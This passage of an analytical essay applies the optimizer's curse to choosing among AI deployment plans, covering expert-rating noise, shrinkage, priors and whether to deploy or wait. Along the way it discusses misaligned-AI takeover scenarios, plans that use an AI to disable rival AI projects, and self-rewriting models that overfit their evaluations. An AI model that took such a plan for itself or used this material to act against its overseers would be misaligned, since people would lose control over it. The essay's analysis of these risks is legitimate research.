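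In the first ratings, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for revised ratings in which the first researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues always compared researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, which is sensible because two people who have talked may agree without either being right.

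For the final test, they kept only strong-confidence ratings and pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also capped how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did not clearly beat chance. Two of those other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

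The recorded discussions give some idea of where the noise comes from. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A second reading or a conversation can remove errors like these. Another 23% of cases came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Rereading the proposal probably wouldn't resolve those disagreements.

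An actor short of experts may want to use AI models as extra evaluators, since they can score a hundred plans in an afternoon, but the same experiment suggests problems with this. Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Repeat scoring measures this kind of momentary error, and the actor can average it out. But the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When they couldn't see the question, they did 17 points better on the 18 affected pairs. A panel made up only of models with this fault would share the mistake and so would not reveal it.

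### From agreement to reliability

To use the 77%, the actor has to turn it into a reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences between plans. If two evaluators' scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, the differences they see between any two plans also have a correlation of ρ. The evaluators put the two plans in the same order when those differences have the same sign, and the chance of that is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving for ρ gives:

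ρ = sin(π · (agreement − 0.5))

Agreement of 50% gives a correlation of 0, 77% gives 0.75, and 100% gives 1. An evaluator's general optimism doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out when the evaluator compares two plans.

Whether 0.75 is the reliability depends on who is agreeing with whom. If evaluators' errors are independent, the correlation between two of them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

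ρ = √(R₁ · R₂)

When both measures are equally reliable, their correlation is R and can be used as it is. When one of them is perfect, because it is the truth itself, R₂ is 1 and the correlation is √R. The actor then has to square it, and 0.75 becomes 0.56. Baig and colleagues call the 77% the accuracy of human experts, but it measures agreement between researchers. The preferred choice in each pair is one researcher's opinion, which they checked against the opinions of others. Both sides are noisy, so 0.75 should not be squared. It is a kind of average of the reliability of confident researchers and that of the researchers who checked them.

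The figure is still too high for the actor's purpose because of how the pairs were chosen. People agree more readily about a strong proposal and a weak one than about two middling ones. For proposals written for different questions, strong-confidence ratings agreed 64% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. Among pairs at least two points apart, agreement was 79%. If the ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread as in the full set, and the correlation stays at 0.43, evaluators will agree on about 76% of pairs that the first evaluator scored two points apart. Leaving out the close calls can therefore account for nearly all of the increase from 64% to 79%.

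An actor can't leave out the close calls. It has to rank every plan on its list, including those its evaluators feel unsure about. The figures from before the last filter are therefore more relevant:

| Ratings compared | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings, any confidence, same question | 53% | 0.09 |
| Revised ratings, strong confidence, same question | 68% | 0.54 |
| The 92 clear-cut pairs | 77% | 0.75 |

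Even the last figure is imprecise. The cap on repeated proposals meant that Baig and colleagues had to drop some pairs, and agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which ones they dropped. Their method also biased agreement slightly downward. For pairs from different questions, they often had to compare one checker's score for the first proposal with another checker's score for the second, so differences in the checkers' general strictness no longer cancelled out. On the 50 pairs where a single checker had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

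On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A developer deciding whether to deploy would give its evaluators far longer, which would reduce their errors. But the evaluators would be judging something much further from their experience than a four-month research project.

The researchers were also judging quality rather than the probability of success. A 5 meant a proposal as good as one from a full-time safety researcher, and such a proposal can be original and important but still likely to fail. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the higher-rated ones did better. The ten researchers also came from only two organisations, so some of their agreement may come from shared mistakes. The data give a rough idea of how noisy expert judgement of untested safety work is, but they can't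 give the actor's σ.

### Why the spread in estimates of catastrophe is not σ

Far more people have published estimates of the risk from AI than have scored plans for reducing it, but the spread of these risk estimates may not be a good measure of σ. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log-odds.

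AI researchers in general are less worried, but they disagree at least as much. The research group AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.6 in log-odds.

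The wording of a question accounts for a little of such a spread. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the median was 5% or 10% depending on the version of the question. Differences between groups of people can be much larger. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the AI experts gave 3% and general experts on existential risk gave 4.75%. The gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts is 2.1 in log-odds, or a factor of eight in the odds. The tournament figures predate ChatGPT, and some participants have surely changed their minds since.

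None of these spreads can serve as σ, because each respondent assessed only one thing. A survey is a single row in the table of scores, and from one row the actor can't tell whether an evaluator is gloomy about everything or dislikes this plan in particular. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe seems to come from differences in general gloominess. Carlsmith got his estimate of 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, such as whether advanced AI systems will seek power in harmful ways and whether people will fail to stop them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the same six steps and got 77%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than sixty. Someone who expects AI systems to be very hard to control will think less of every plan that depends on controlling one. If Carlsmith and Soares both scored the ten plans in the running example, Soares would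 probably give much lower figures throughout, but they might well agree on which plan is best.

An actor that used 1.35 as its σ would therefore treat a general difference in outlook as if it could change the ranking, and would expect a larger overestimate than it should.

The surveys can still give a rough ceiling on σ. The spread in answers to a single question includes both shared and plan-specific error, so if evaluators disagree about a deployment plan as much as safety leaders do about catastrophe, σ must be below 1.35. The three evaluators in the table have a combined spread of √(1 + 0.75), or 1.32, almost the same as the safety leaders'. If only a quarter of the safety leaders' variance were plan-specific, σ would be about 0.7.

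### A range for σ

The researchers' ratings point to a similar range. A reliability R translates into a σ if the actor knows how much the plans really differ:

σ = τ · √((1 − R) / R)

With the running example's τ of 0.5, the 68% agreement among confident researchers gives a σ of about 0.5, and the 53% agreement among first ratings gives about 1.55. Until somebody scores real deployment plans, 0.5 to 1.5 is a defensible range for one evaluator's σ, and 1 is a reasonable middle value. For the ten plans of the running example, the range works out like this:

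| σ | Reliability | Pairs that two evaluators order alike | Top plan's estimate | Its true chance | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 56% | 10% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 53% | 19% | 2.5% | 8.9 |

An actor with its own evaluators can find its place in the table by counting how often two of them rank a pair of plans the same way. It will need many pairs to distinguish an agreement rate of 56% from one of 53%.

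The range for σ is more likely to be too low than too high. Mistakes that estimators share about a plan don't show up as disagreement, and if these have a standard deviation of 0.75, they raise a σ of 1 to 1.25. Levels of agreement also determine only the ratio of σ to τ. If deployment plans differ twice as much as the running example assumes, the same levels of agreement imply a σ between about 1 and 3, although the spread in the surveys makes the upper part of that range hard to believe.

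The estimate more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the true chance falls only from 3.4% to 2.5%. The true chance changes little because the prior is narrow. When nearly all plans of this kind have between a 1% and 5% chance of success, no amount of noise in the scores can move the top plan's true chance very far, and the centre of the prior matters more than the exact value of σ.

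## Shrinking the estimates

An actor that has a prior and a value for σ can correct the winning plan's estimate by moving it toward the centre of the prior, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. Noisier estimates have to move further.

### The formula

Let x be a plan's estimated log-odds and θ its true log-odds. As before, θ is normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and x around θ with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so once the actor has seen x, the probability of any particular θ is proportional to:

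exp(−(θ − m)² / 2τ²) · exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²)

The product is another normal curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak, the pull of the prior balances the pull of the estimate:

(θ − m) / τ² = (x − θ) / σ²

Solving for θ gives the correction:

corrected log-odds = m + k·(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The factor k, the reliability from the previous section, is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior centre that remains after the correction. In the running example, k is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. An estimate of 10% lies 1.69 above the centre in log-odds, and a fifth of that is 0.34. The corrected log-odds are −3.89 + 0.34 = −3.55, which is a probability of 2.8%.

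With the prior centred on 2% and τ = 0.5, other estimates come out like this:

| Estimate | Corrected, σ = 0.5 (k = 0.5) | Corrected, σ = 1 (k = 0.2) | Corrected, σ = 1.5 (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |

Shrinkage is not general pessimism, since an estimate of 1% goes up.

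The corrected figure of 2.8% is still uncertain. Its standard deviation in log-odds is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/σ²), or 0.45 in the running example, so the winner's true chance lies between 1.8% and 4.3% about two thirds of the time. That range extends further above 2.8% than below it, so the mean probability is slightly higher, at 3.0%. An actor that weighs the plan's chance against the stakes should use the mean, because it is the rate at which plans like this one would succeed.

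### Why the winner needs no second correction

The number of plans, n, does not appear in the formula. A plan with an estimate of 10% has a corrected chance of 2.8% whether it beat nine rivals or ninety-nine. Longer lists cause larger overestimates, as found earlier, by producing higher top estimates, and the formula accounts for this by taking more off higher estimates.

Smith and Winkler explain why the actor can ignore the selection. When they call the estimates unbiased, they hold the true values fixed. But when choosing a plan, the actor knows the estimates and not the true values, so it should hold the estimates fixed instead. Across all the cases in which an actor with this prior gets exactly these ten estimates, the plans' true chances vary, and a plan's corrected log-odds are the average of its true log-odds. The same plan ranks first every time because the estimates are the same,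 so the actor learns nothing new from its rank. The winner's corrected log-odds are therefore right on average, like every other plan's.

An actor that shrinks the estimate and then subtracts the 1.38 overestimate expected from selection corrects for the same bias twice. It would put the chosen plan's chance of success at 0.7%, which is too low by a factor of four.

In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, shrinkage with a correct prior removed the average error, however strict the selection threshold was. The paper's team, at Meta, also tested shrinkage on 167 real experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. It brought the original results closer to the repeats, cutting the average error by 12%.

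It also shrank some real winners too far. The team preferred hybrid shrinkage, which widens the prior for results far from the centre, so extreme results shrink less. This method cut the average error by 21%. In the running example, it would turn an estimate of 10% into about 4% instead of 2.8%, and one of 50% into about 31% instead of 4.3%. Which method is closer to the truth depends on how often a really good plan turns up, a disputed question that a later section discusses.

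The argument also requires the actor to use every estimate that influenced the choice. The Meta team gives the example of a company that tests one product change repeatedly and counts only the tests that passed. Shrinking each of those results separately does not remove the bias. The same problem affects the minister in the earlier example, who had one plan assessed four times and kept the highest figure. If the plan's true chance is 2%, the highest of four assessments averages about 5.4%, and shrinking that figure alone lowers it only to 2.4%. The minister's staff should average all four assessments in log-odds and shrink the average.

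### When the order changes

If all the estimates are equally noisy, they all shrink by the same factor, so the plan that ranked first still ranks first, but the actor expects less from it.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can reverse the plans' ranking. Suppose the actor has a well-understood plan with an estimate of 8% and a σ of 0.5, and an exotic one with an estimate of 15% and a σ of 1.5. Shrinking halves the first estimate's distance from the prior centre, which lowers it to about 4%. It cuts the second estimate's distance to a tenth, which lowers it to about 2.5%. The exotic plan would need an initial estimate of 97% to match the well-understood plan.

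A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is marked with the number of coins it holds plus a random error. One box is marked 50, with an error of zero. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their errors can be up to 19 coins either way, and their marked figures run from 36 to 60. Anyone who took the box marked 60 would get five fewer coins than if they had taken the box marked 50.

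Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied an extreme form of this. In some settings, early success makes later success more likely, which amplifies the effect of early luck. The most exceptional results tend to occur in these settings. According to *A normative theory of luck*, a later review of such models, luck can then outweigh merit so heavily that exceptional success is a sign of lower merit.

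Something similar can happen to a list of deployment plans. Suppose half the plans are of a familiar kind, with a σ of 0.25, and half are of a novel kind, with a σ of 2, and the leadership doesn't know which are which. Both kinds have the running example's prior. About half the plans with an estimate of 5% are familiar, and a plan with that estimate has a corrected chance of 3.0%. Of the plans with an estimate of 10%, 19 in 20 are novel, and the corrected chance is only 2.3%. A leadership that picks a 10% plan over a 5% plan therefore predictably picks the worse one.

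Repeated selection can do the same kind of damage. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This can happen when the noise has a long tail, meaning very large errors are fairly common, because an extreme result is then weak evidence of skill.

The remedy is to shrink each plan's estimate by its own k and then rank the plans. That requires a σ for each plan, but the disagreement among three evaluators gives only a very rough estimate of it. The actor will probably do better by sorting the plans into a few kinds, such as those that need new science and those that don't, and estimating one σ for each kind.

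### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim tells his students that choosing by corrected values removes the curse, and then asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. This matters a great deal here because, with a k of 0.2, the prior centre gets four fifths of the weight in the corrected log-odds. The winner's 10% estimate would shrink to 0.9% if the centre were 0.5% instead of 2%, and to 5.8% if it were 5%.

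One source for a baseline success rate is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count as precedents. For a deployment plan, the natural class would be first attempts at hard technical projects, but nobody seems to have compiled their success rates. Anyone who wants such a figure has to collect the cases themselves, including the failures that few people remember.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, went through this exercise for the opposite event, an AI catastrophe. His classes include species displaced by a more intelligent one, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and product defects. For events that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by an invention, he used a standard rule that amounts to adding half an occurrence and one trial to the record:

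rate = (occurrences + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

If the actor finds 24 comparable projects and all of them failed, the rule gives 0.5/25, or 2%, which is the centre used in the running example. But the answer depends on which projects count as comparable. With ten failures the rule gives 4.5%, and with a hundred it gives 0.5%. Freitas-Groff had the same problem on a larger scale, with priors for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 that ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. He recommends starting with reference classes and then adjusting the estimate by argument.

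The candidate plans themselves are another source. Their average estimate gives m, and since real differences and errors add up to the observed spread, subtracting the noise leaves the real differences:

τ² = variance of the estimates − σ²

In the previous section's made-up scores, the plan averages had a variance of 0.6, of which 0.27 came from real differences between plans, so k is 0.27/0.6, or 0.45. Shrinking lowers plan 1's average from 4.3% to 2.7% and raises plan 4's from 0.7% to 1.2%.

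Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this method on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four new versions, and the researchers scored them on a small set of questions and on a large held-out set. With 16 questions in the small set, the best-scoring versions' average lead over their rivals was about 5 percentage points too large. Hu and Tang estimated the reliability from the spread of the scores minus the noise, and shrinking by that factor brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of the right value. In a single run, though, the estimated reliability was typically off by 0.12 to 0.21, which would be a serious error for an actor whose true k is 0.2.

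Ten plans are too few to estimate τ precisely. In the running example, there is a 38% chance that the ten estimates vary less than expected from noise alone. The subtraction then gives a negative number, so the actor has to treat τ as zero and shrink every estimate to the average. One time in twenty, the estimated τ² exceeds 1.35, more than five times its true value, and an estimate of 10% shrinks only to about 5%.

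The average of the candidates' estimates is an even worse guide to m, because it includes any error the estimates share. Suppose again that the analysts trust their AI system too much and add 1 to every plan's log-odds. The estimates then centre on 5.3% instead of 2%, and shrinking toward that centre lowers the winner's estimate from 24% to 7%, although its true chance is 2.8%.

A hierarchical model combines the two sources by giving m and τ priors based on the reference class, then updating them with the candidates' estimates. Gelman notes that he and two colleagues used such a model in 2007 to evaluate decision trees, and that Smith and Winkler had independently used one in 2006 to choose among options with different levels of uncertainty. Gelman does not say how to choose the priors.

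Suppose the reference class suggests 2%, but the actor thinks that figure could easily be off by 1 in log-odds. The ten estimates average 5.3%, which is 1 higher in log-odds, and the winner's is 24%. The analysts' general optimism has a standard deviation of 0.87, as in the table of scores. Under the model, 0.53 of the gap between the average and the reference class comes from these plans being better than the class, 0.40 from the analysts' optimism, and the rest from chance. The winner's estimate then shrinks to 4.7%, compared with 3.4% using the reference class alone and 7% using the candidates alone.

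### Asking new evaluators

The actor can also correct the estimate for the winning plan without a prior by having new evaluators score that plan, since their errors did not affect which plan was chosen.

This holds only if the new evaluators are independent. They should not see the old scores or know which plan won, so it makes sense to give them the winner along with a few other plans. They also should not share the original evaluators' training and sources. And the actor has to accept their scores. If it drops the winner after a poor result, sends the runner-up to another panel and carries on until a plan does well, it is selecting on the new scores too.

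Averaging the new scores with the old ones brings back part of the overestimate. *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (2026) works this out for drug trials in which a first stage picks the most promising dose and a second stage tests it on new patients. Pooling the two stages leaves a fraction of the first-stage bias equal to the first stage's share of all the patients who took the chosen dose. In the running example, averaging one old score with two new ones would keep a third of the 1.38, so the plan's odds would still be too high by a factor of 1.6. An actor with no prior should use only the new scores. An actor with a prior it trusts can use all the scores, weighting each source by the inverse of its variance, because the prior then offsets the old score's inflation.

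New scores are unbiased but noisy. A single new evaluator with a σ of 1 would score a plan with a true chance of 2.8% between 1% and 7% about two thirds of the time. If the actor's prior is right, five new evaluators together are as accurate as the shrunken estimate, with an error of 0.45 in log-odds. Hu and Tang found the same limit when they scored the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual figures were still off by about 6 points.

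Asking the same evaluators repeatedly makes the overestimate much worse. When Hu and Tang's models kept revising their instructions to do better on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions. A developer that revises its deployment plan until the same three advisers are happy with it can expect a similar overestimate.

### Which correction suits which goal

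*Valuing Winners*, by Berman, Zhang and Zhao, shows that the best correction method depends on the decision-maker's purpose. It defines three quantities. The selective winner's curse is the overestimate as defined here. The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. Regret is the best option's true value minus the winner's true value, which is what the decision-maker loses by picking the wrong option.

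A simple identity links them:

selective curse − global curse = regret

In the running example, the winner's estimate is on average 1.38 above its own true log-odds and 0.95 above those of the best plan, so the average regret is 0.43. Shrinkage reduces the average overestimate of 1.38 to zero but leaves the regret unchanged, because with equal noise it doesn't change which plan wins. The corrected estimate is therefore on average 0.43 below the best plan's true log-odds.

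Berman and colleagues compared methods in simulated experiments with two treatments. In sample splitting, half the data picks the winner and the other half estimates its value. Cross-fitting does this twice, with the halves swapped, and averages the results. The bootstrap redraws the data many times to see how much selection inflates the winner, and subtracts that amount. These are the methods they recommend:

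| Goal | Treatments equal | Small to moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No average error about the winner's own value | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| No average error about the best treatment's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Lowest regret | Does not matter | No correction | No correction |

If we treat evaluators as experimental subjects, two plans in the running example typically differ by a little over half the standard deviation of one evaluator's score, which Berman and colleagues would call a moderate difference. But their smallest experiment had ten people per treatment, and few actors will have ten evaluators per plan, so noise is a bigger problem here than in any of their simulations.

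The actor needs the winner's own value, for which the recommended method in the table is cross-fitting. That recommendation is based on average error over many decisions, but someone who decides once should care more about how far off a single estimate is likely to be, which mean squared error measures. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error in simulations that Berman and colleagues based on data from a commercial testing platform, where many versions compete and most differences are small or zero. Cross-fitting can also select a different plan from each half of the data, in which case the averaged estimate describes neither plan.

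Splitting the evaluators makes the choice less accurate. Suppose the actor has ten evaluators for its ten plans. If all ten help to rank the plans, the winner's true chance is about 3.8%, and the shrinkage estimate of it has an error of 0.27 in log-odds. If five rank the plans and the other five assess the winner, its true chance is about 3.5% and the error rises to 0.45, but the estimate no longer depends on the prior.

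## Comparing the corrected plan with waiting

When the estimates are equally noisy, the optimizer's curse doesn't change which plan the actor should pick, but it can change whether the actor should deploy any plan at all. The top plan's estimate is inflated because the actor selected that plan for its high estimate. The estimate for waiting usually hasn't gone through this kind of selection, so comparing the two without a correction favors deploying.

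Suppose the actor in the running example puts w, the chance of survival if it waits, at 5%. The top plan's true chance is about 3%, so deploying it would cut humanity's chances by two fifths. An actor who relied on the plan's estimate of 10% would instead expect deploying to double those chances.

An actor that ignores the curse will usually deploy a plan when it should have waited. With ten plans and the running example's prior and noise, the highest estimate is above 5% on about 89% of lists, but the plan with that estimate has a true chance above 5% on only about 10% of those lists. An actor that shrinks the estimates first would find a plan worth deploying on fewer than one list in a thousand. So if failures are final, the prior and the noise are almost enough to decide in favor of waiting before anyone assesses a plan.

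### The break-even

If a failed deployment is final, the actor survives with probability s if it deploys and w if it waits. It should deploy only if s is greater than w.

Some failures might leave the world much as it was. The AI might refuse the task, for example, or an attempt to disable rival projects might fizzle out. Let r be the share of failures that are harmless in this sense. After such a failure the actor is back to waiting, with a survival probability of w, so deploying is better than waiting if:

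s + (1 − s)·r·w > w

Collecting the terms in s gives the break-even:

s > w(1 − r) / (1 − r·w)

With w at 5% and r at 0.5, a plan must have a chance of success above 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%, to be better than waiting, so a plan with a 3% chance is slightly better. The threshold stays the same if the actor could follow a harmless failure with another, equally good plan, because a second attempt is worth making exactly when the first one was.

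These are the bars for other values:

| Survival if the actor waits (w) | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | 14% | 7.7% |

The actor also has to estimate r, and the error that inflated s may have inflated r too. The 10% plan in the earlier example had a 50% chance that the AI causes no catastrophe itself and a 20% chance that the act then works. Then 40 of every 90 failures are harmless, so r is 0.44. Now suppose s is really 3%. If the analysts were wrong only about whether the act would work, the true figures are 50% and 6%, so r is 0.48, the bar is 2.6%, and the plan passes. If they were wrong only about the AI, the true figures are 15% and 20%, so r is 0.12, the bar is 4.4%, and the plan fails. The actor therefore needs to know which part of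 the estimate was too high, as well as the true chance of success.

An otherwise harmless failure can also make waiting worse. Suppose half of w depends on an agreement with other countries, and a botched attempt to disable their AI projects ends the talks. Waiting after the failure then gives a 2.5% chance of survival instead of 5%. With r at 0.5, the bar rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, so the 3% plan is again worse than waiting.

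### What waiting contains

The survival probability w covers everything that could still go well if the actor holds back. Rivals might hold back too, their systems might turn out to be controllable, governments might step in, or somebody might think of a better plan.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of how governments might step in. In its recommended scenario, called Plan A, the United States proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China agrees. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on controlling the chips that AI runs on. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. *AI 2040* estimates that this would account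 for 98.5% of existing chips. AI development would continue under a common ceiling and then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Those AIs would spend the following years on alignment research under heavy guard.

Rodriguez and Cox summarize a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director. They report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happens, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%. Multiplying the chance that it happens by the 85% chance of then avoiding catastrophe gives 4% to 17%. This path alone could therefore account for nearly all of a w of 5%, or for more than three times that much.

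Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a company blog article, gives somewhat lower figures from one of the scenario's supplements. There, five of the authors put the odds of Plan A at 3–15% and the chance that it avoids a takeover by misaligned AI at 70–81%. Multiplying these ranges gives a contribution of about 2–12%.

The other paths also matter. Hamamoto reports that the authors consider an almost unrestrained race the most likely outcome, at 25–50%. Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, gives such a race a 25% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, while Kokotajlo gives it 10% and Greenblatt 55%. In Greenblatt's separate 2025 estimates, even a world in which hardly anybody tries has a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover. A w of 5% is therefore much lower than most of these figures, although they all come from people who take the danger very seriously. At a w of 25%, the top plan in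 the running example would be worse than waiting, even at its uncorrected 10%, unless well over half of its failures were harmless.

The actor should also judge both options by the same standard of success. Avoiding an AI takeover is a lower standard than a good future, since a dictator might control the AI. According to Hamamoto, Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but a 42% chance of a great future. For a race, the figures are 25% and 10%. Counting only a great future as success for waiting, but counting avoiding takeover as success for deployment, biases the comparison toward deployment.

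Plan A itself came out best in a comparison of several plans. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of", and Lifland's supplement compares it with sabotaging China's AI projects, two milder slowdowns and a race. Its estimated chance of success is therefore probably somewhat too high. But correcting an error of a given size in log-odds lowers Plan A's chance by a much smaller proportion than a long shot's. If Plan A's odds were too high by a factor of four, like those of the top plan in the running example, its chance would fall from 72% to 39%, while the same correction would take a long shot from 10% to 3%. Plan A's odds are probably inflated by less than that, because people had reason to expect a longer slowdown to be safer before anyone estimated its chance of success. The 5–20% chance that governments adopt the plan at all is a bigger source of doubt about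 w.

Waiting also gives the actor time to assess its plans better. If another year of analysis cut σ from 1 to 0.5 in the running example, the top-ranked plan's true chance of success would rise from 2.8% to 3.4%, because the actor would more often pick a good plan. That gain justifies a year's delay if the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is below about 18%. A greater risk would be justified if waiting also produced new plans or improved the AI.

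The value of waiting eventually declines, however. *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons why even a successful slowdown has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two:

- Arms control agreements tend to break down. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Either side could train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that nobody has found, although the scenario's authors calculate that this would take more than ten years.
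- Better chips and algorithms will in time allow people to train dangerous systems on hardware small enough to hide.

An actor that waits should therefore keep re-estimating w.

### Selection in the estimate of doom

An actor's low w may also result from selection. Suppose its analysts have ten ways of estimating the chance of survival if it waits, each unbiased with an independent error of 0.5 in log-odds, and the true figure is 10%. If the leadership adopts the lowest of the ten estimates, it will typically put w at 4.9%. It would then compare an estimated 10% for deploying with 5% for waiting, when the true figures are 3% and 10%.

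This applies only to competing estimates of the same thing. If the ten estimates were for ten different ways AI could cause a catastrophe, the actor should combine them, and each new danger would lower w.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure this kind of selection. In its model, a researcher estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity, then ranks them. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random factor, and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. In a typical run, the top threat's estimated chance of causing extinction is about 1%, while its true chance is about one in a million. The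 median overestimate is a factor of 60,000.

titotal varied the settings one at a time. With only ten threats the factor was still around 1,000, and when the researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top one still came out about ten times too high. The overestimate disappeared only under a combination of favourable settings.

The size of the errors matters most, and titotal's setting is very high for AI. It equals a standard deviation of 4.6 in log-odds, while the surveys of safety leaders and AI researchers suggested about 1.35 and 1.6 for AI risk. With those values and everything else unchanged, titotal's model overestimates the top threat by a factor of about 6 or 12, which is still large but thousands of times smaller than the one in the title. Errors that all the respondents share would raise the factor.

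The assumed power law also excludes most of the possibilities the model is supposed to test. It implies a chance of only about 1 in 1,000 that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. A researcher in this model who reports a serious danger is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever the evidence. The commenter Jack_S made a similar objection and added that several people had identified the risk from AI independently, often well before anybody ranked threats. titotal admits that the power law is the most likely weak point, but suspects that people in a close-knit field have passed one early overestimate to each other. That may explain some of the agreement, but the model provides no evidence of it.

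It also doesn't fit an actor who is nearly certain of doom. Multiplying a probability makes sense when the probability is small, but an estimated risk of 95% can't be too low by a factor of 100, and titotal caps estimates at 100%. The example of the ten estimates is a better guide for such an actor, because moderate noise is enough to halve w there.

Some errors affect both sides of the comparison. An actor that thinks alignment is harder than it is will underestimate both its own plan's chances and its rivals' chances of controlling their systems. If that halves the odds on both sides, the plan falls from 3% to about 1.5% and waiting falls from 5% to about 2.6%, so waiting is still better. The errors that reverse the decision affect only one side, as when an actor trusts its own AI but distrusts everyone else's.

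### When any one of several actors can deploy

So far a single actor has made the decision. Suppose instead that five companies could each deploy the same plan. The plan's true chance of success is 3%, w is 5%, and failure is final. All five companies have corrected for their own selection, so their estimates are right on average. The companies still differ in general optimism, with a standard deviation of 0.87 in log-odds, as the three evaluators did in the earlier table of scores.

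Each company has a 27% chance of rating the plan above 5% and deploying it. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 79%, and with ten companies it would be 96%. The most optimistic of the five typically rates the plan at about 8%, and its rating determines the outcome for everyone.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this effect the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the action happens more often than it should, even if everybody means well and judges carefully. General optimism doesn't affect how a company ranks its own plans, but here it determines which company acts.

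If the companies required three of the five to agree, the chance of deployment would fall from 79% to 13%. Rivals may not be willing to vote, but a company can also correct its estimate alone. Its decision matters only if the others have held back, and in that case it is probably the most optimistic of the five. It can allow for this by subtracting about 1 from its log-odds, so it would deploy only if it originally rated the plan above roughly 13%. If all five did this, the chance that any of them deploys would be about 18%.

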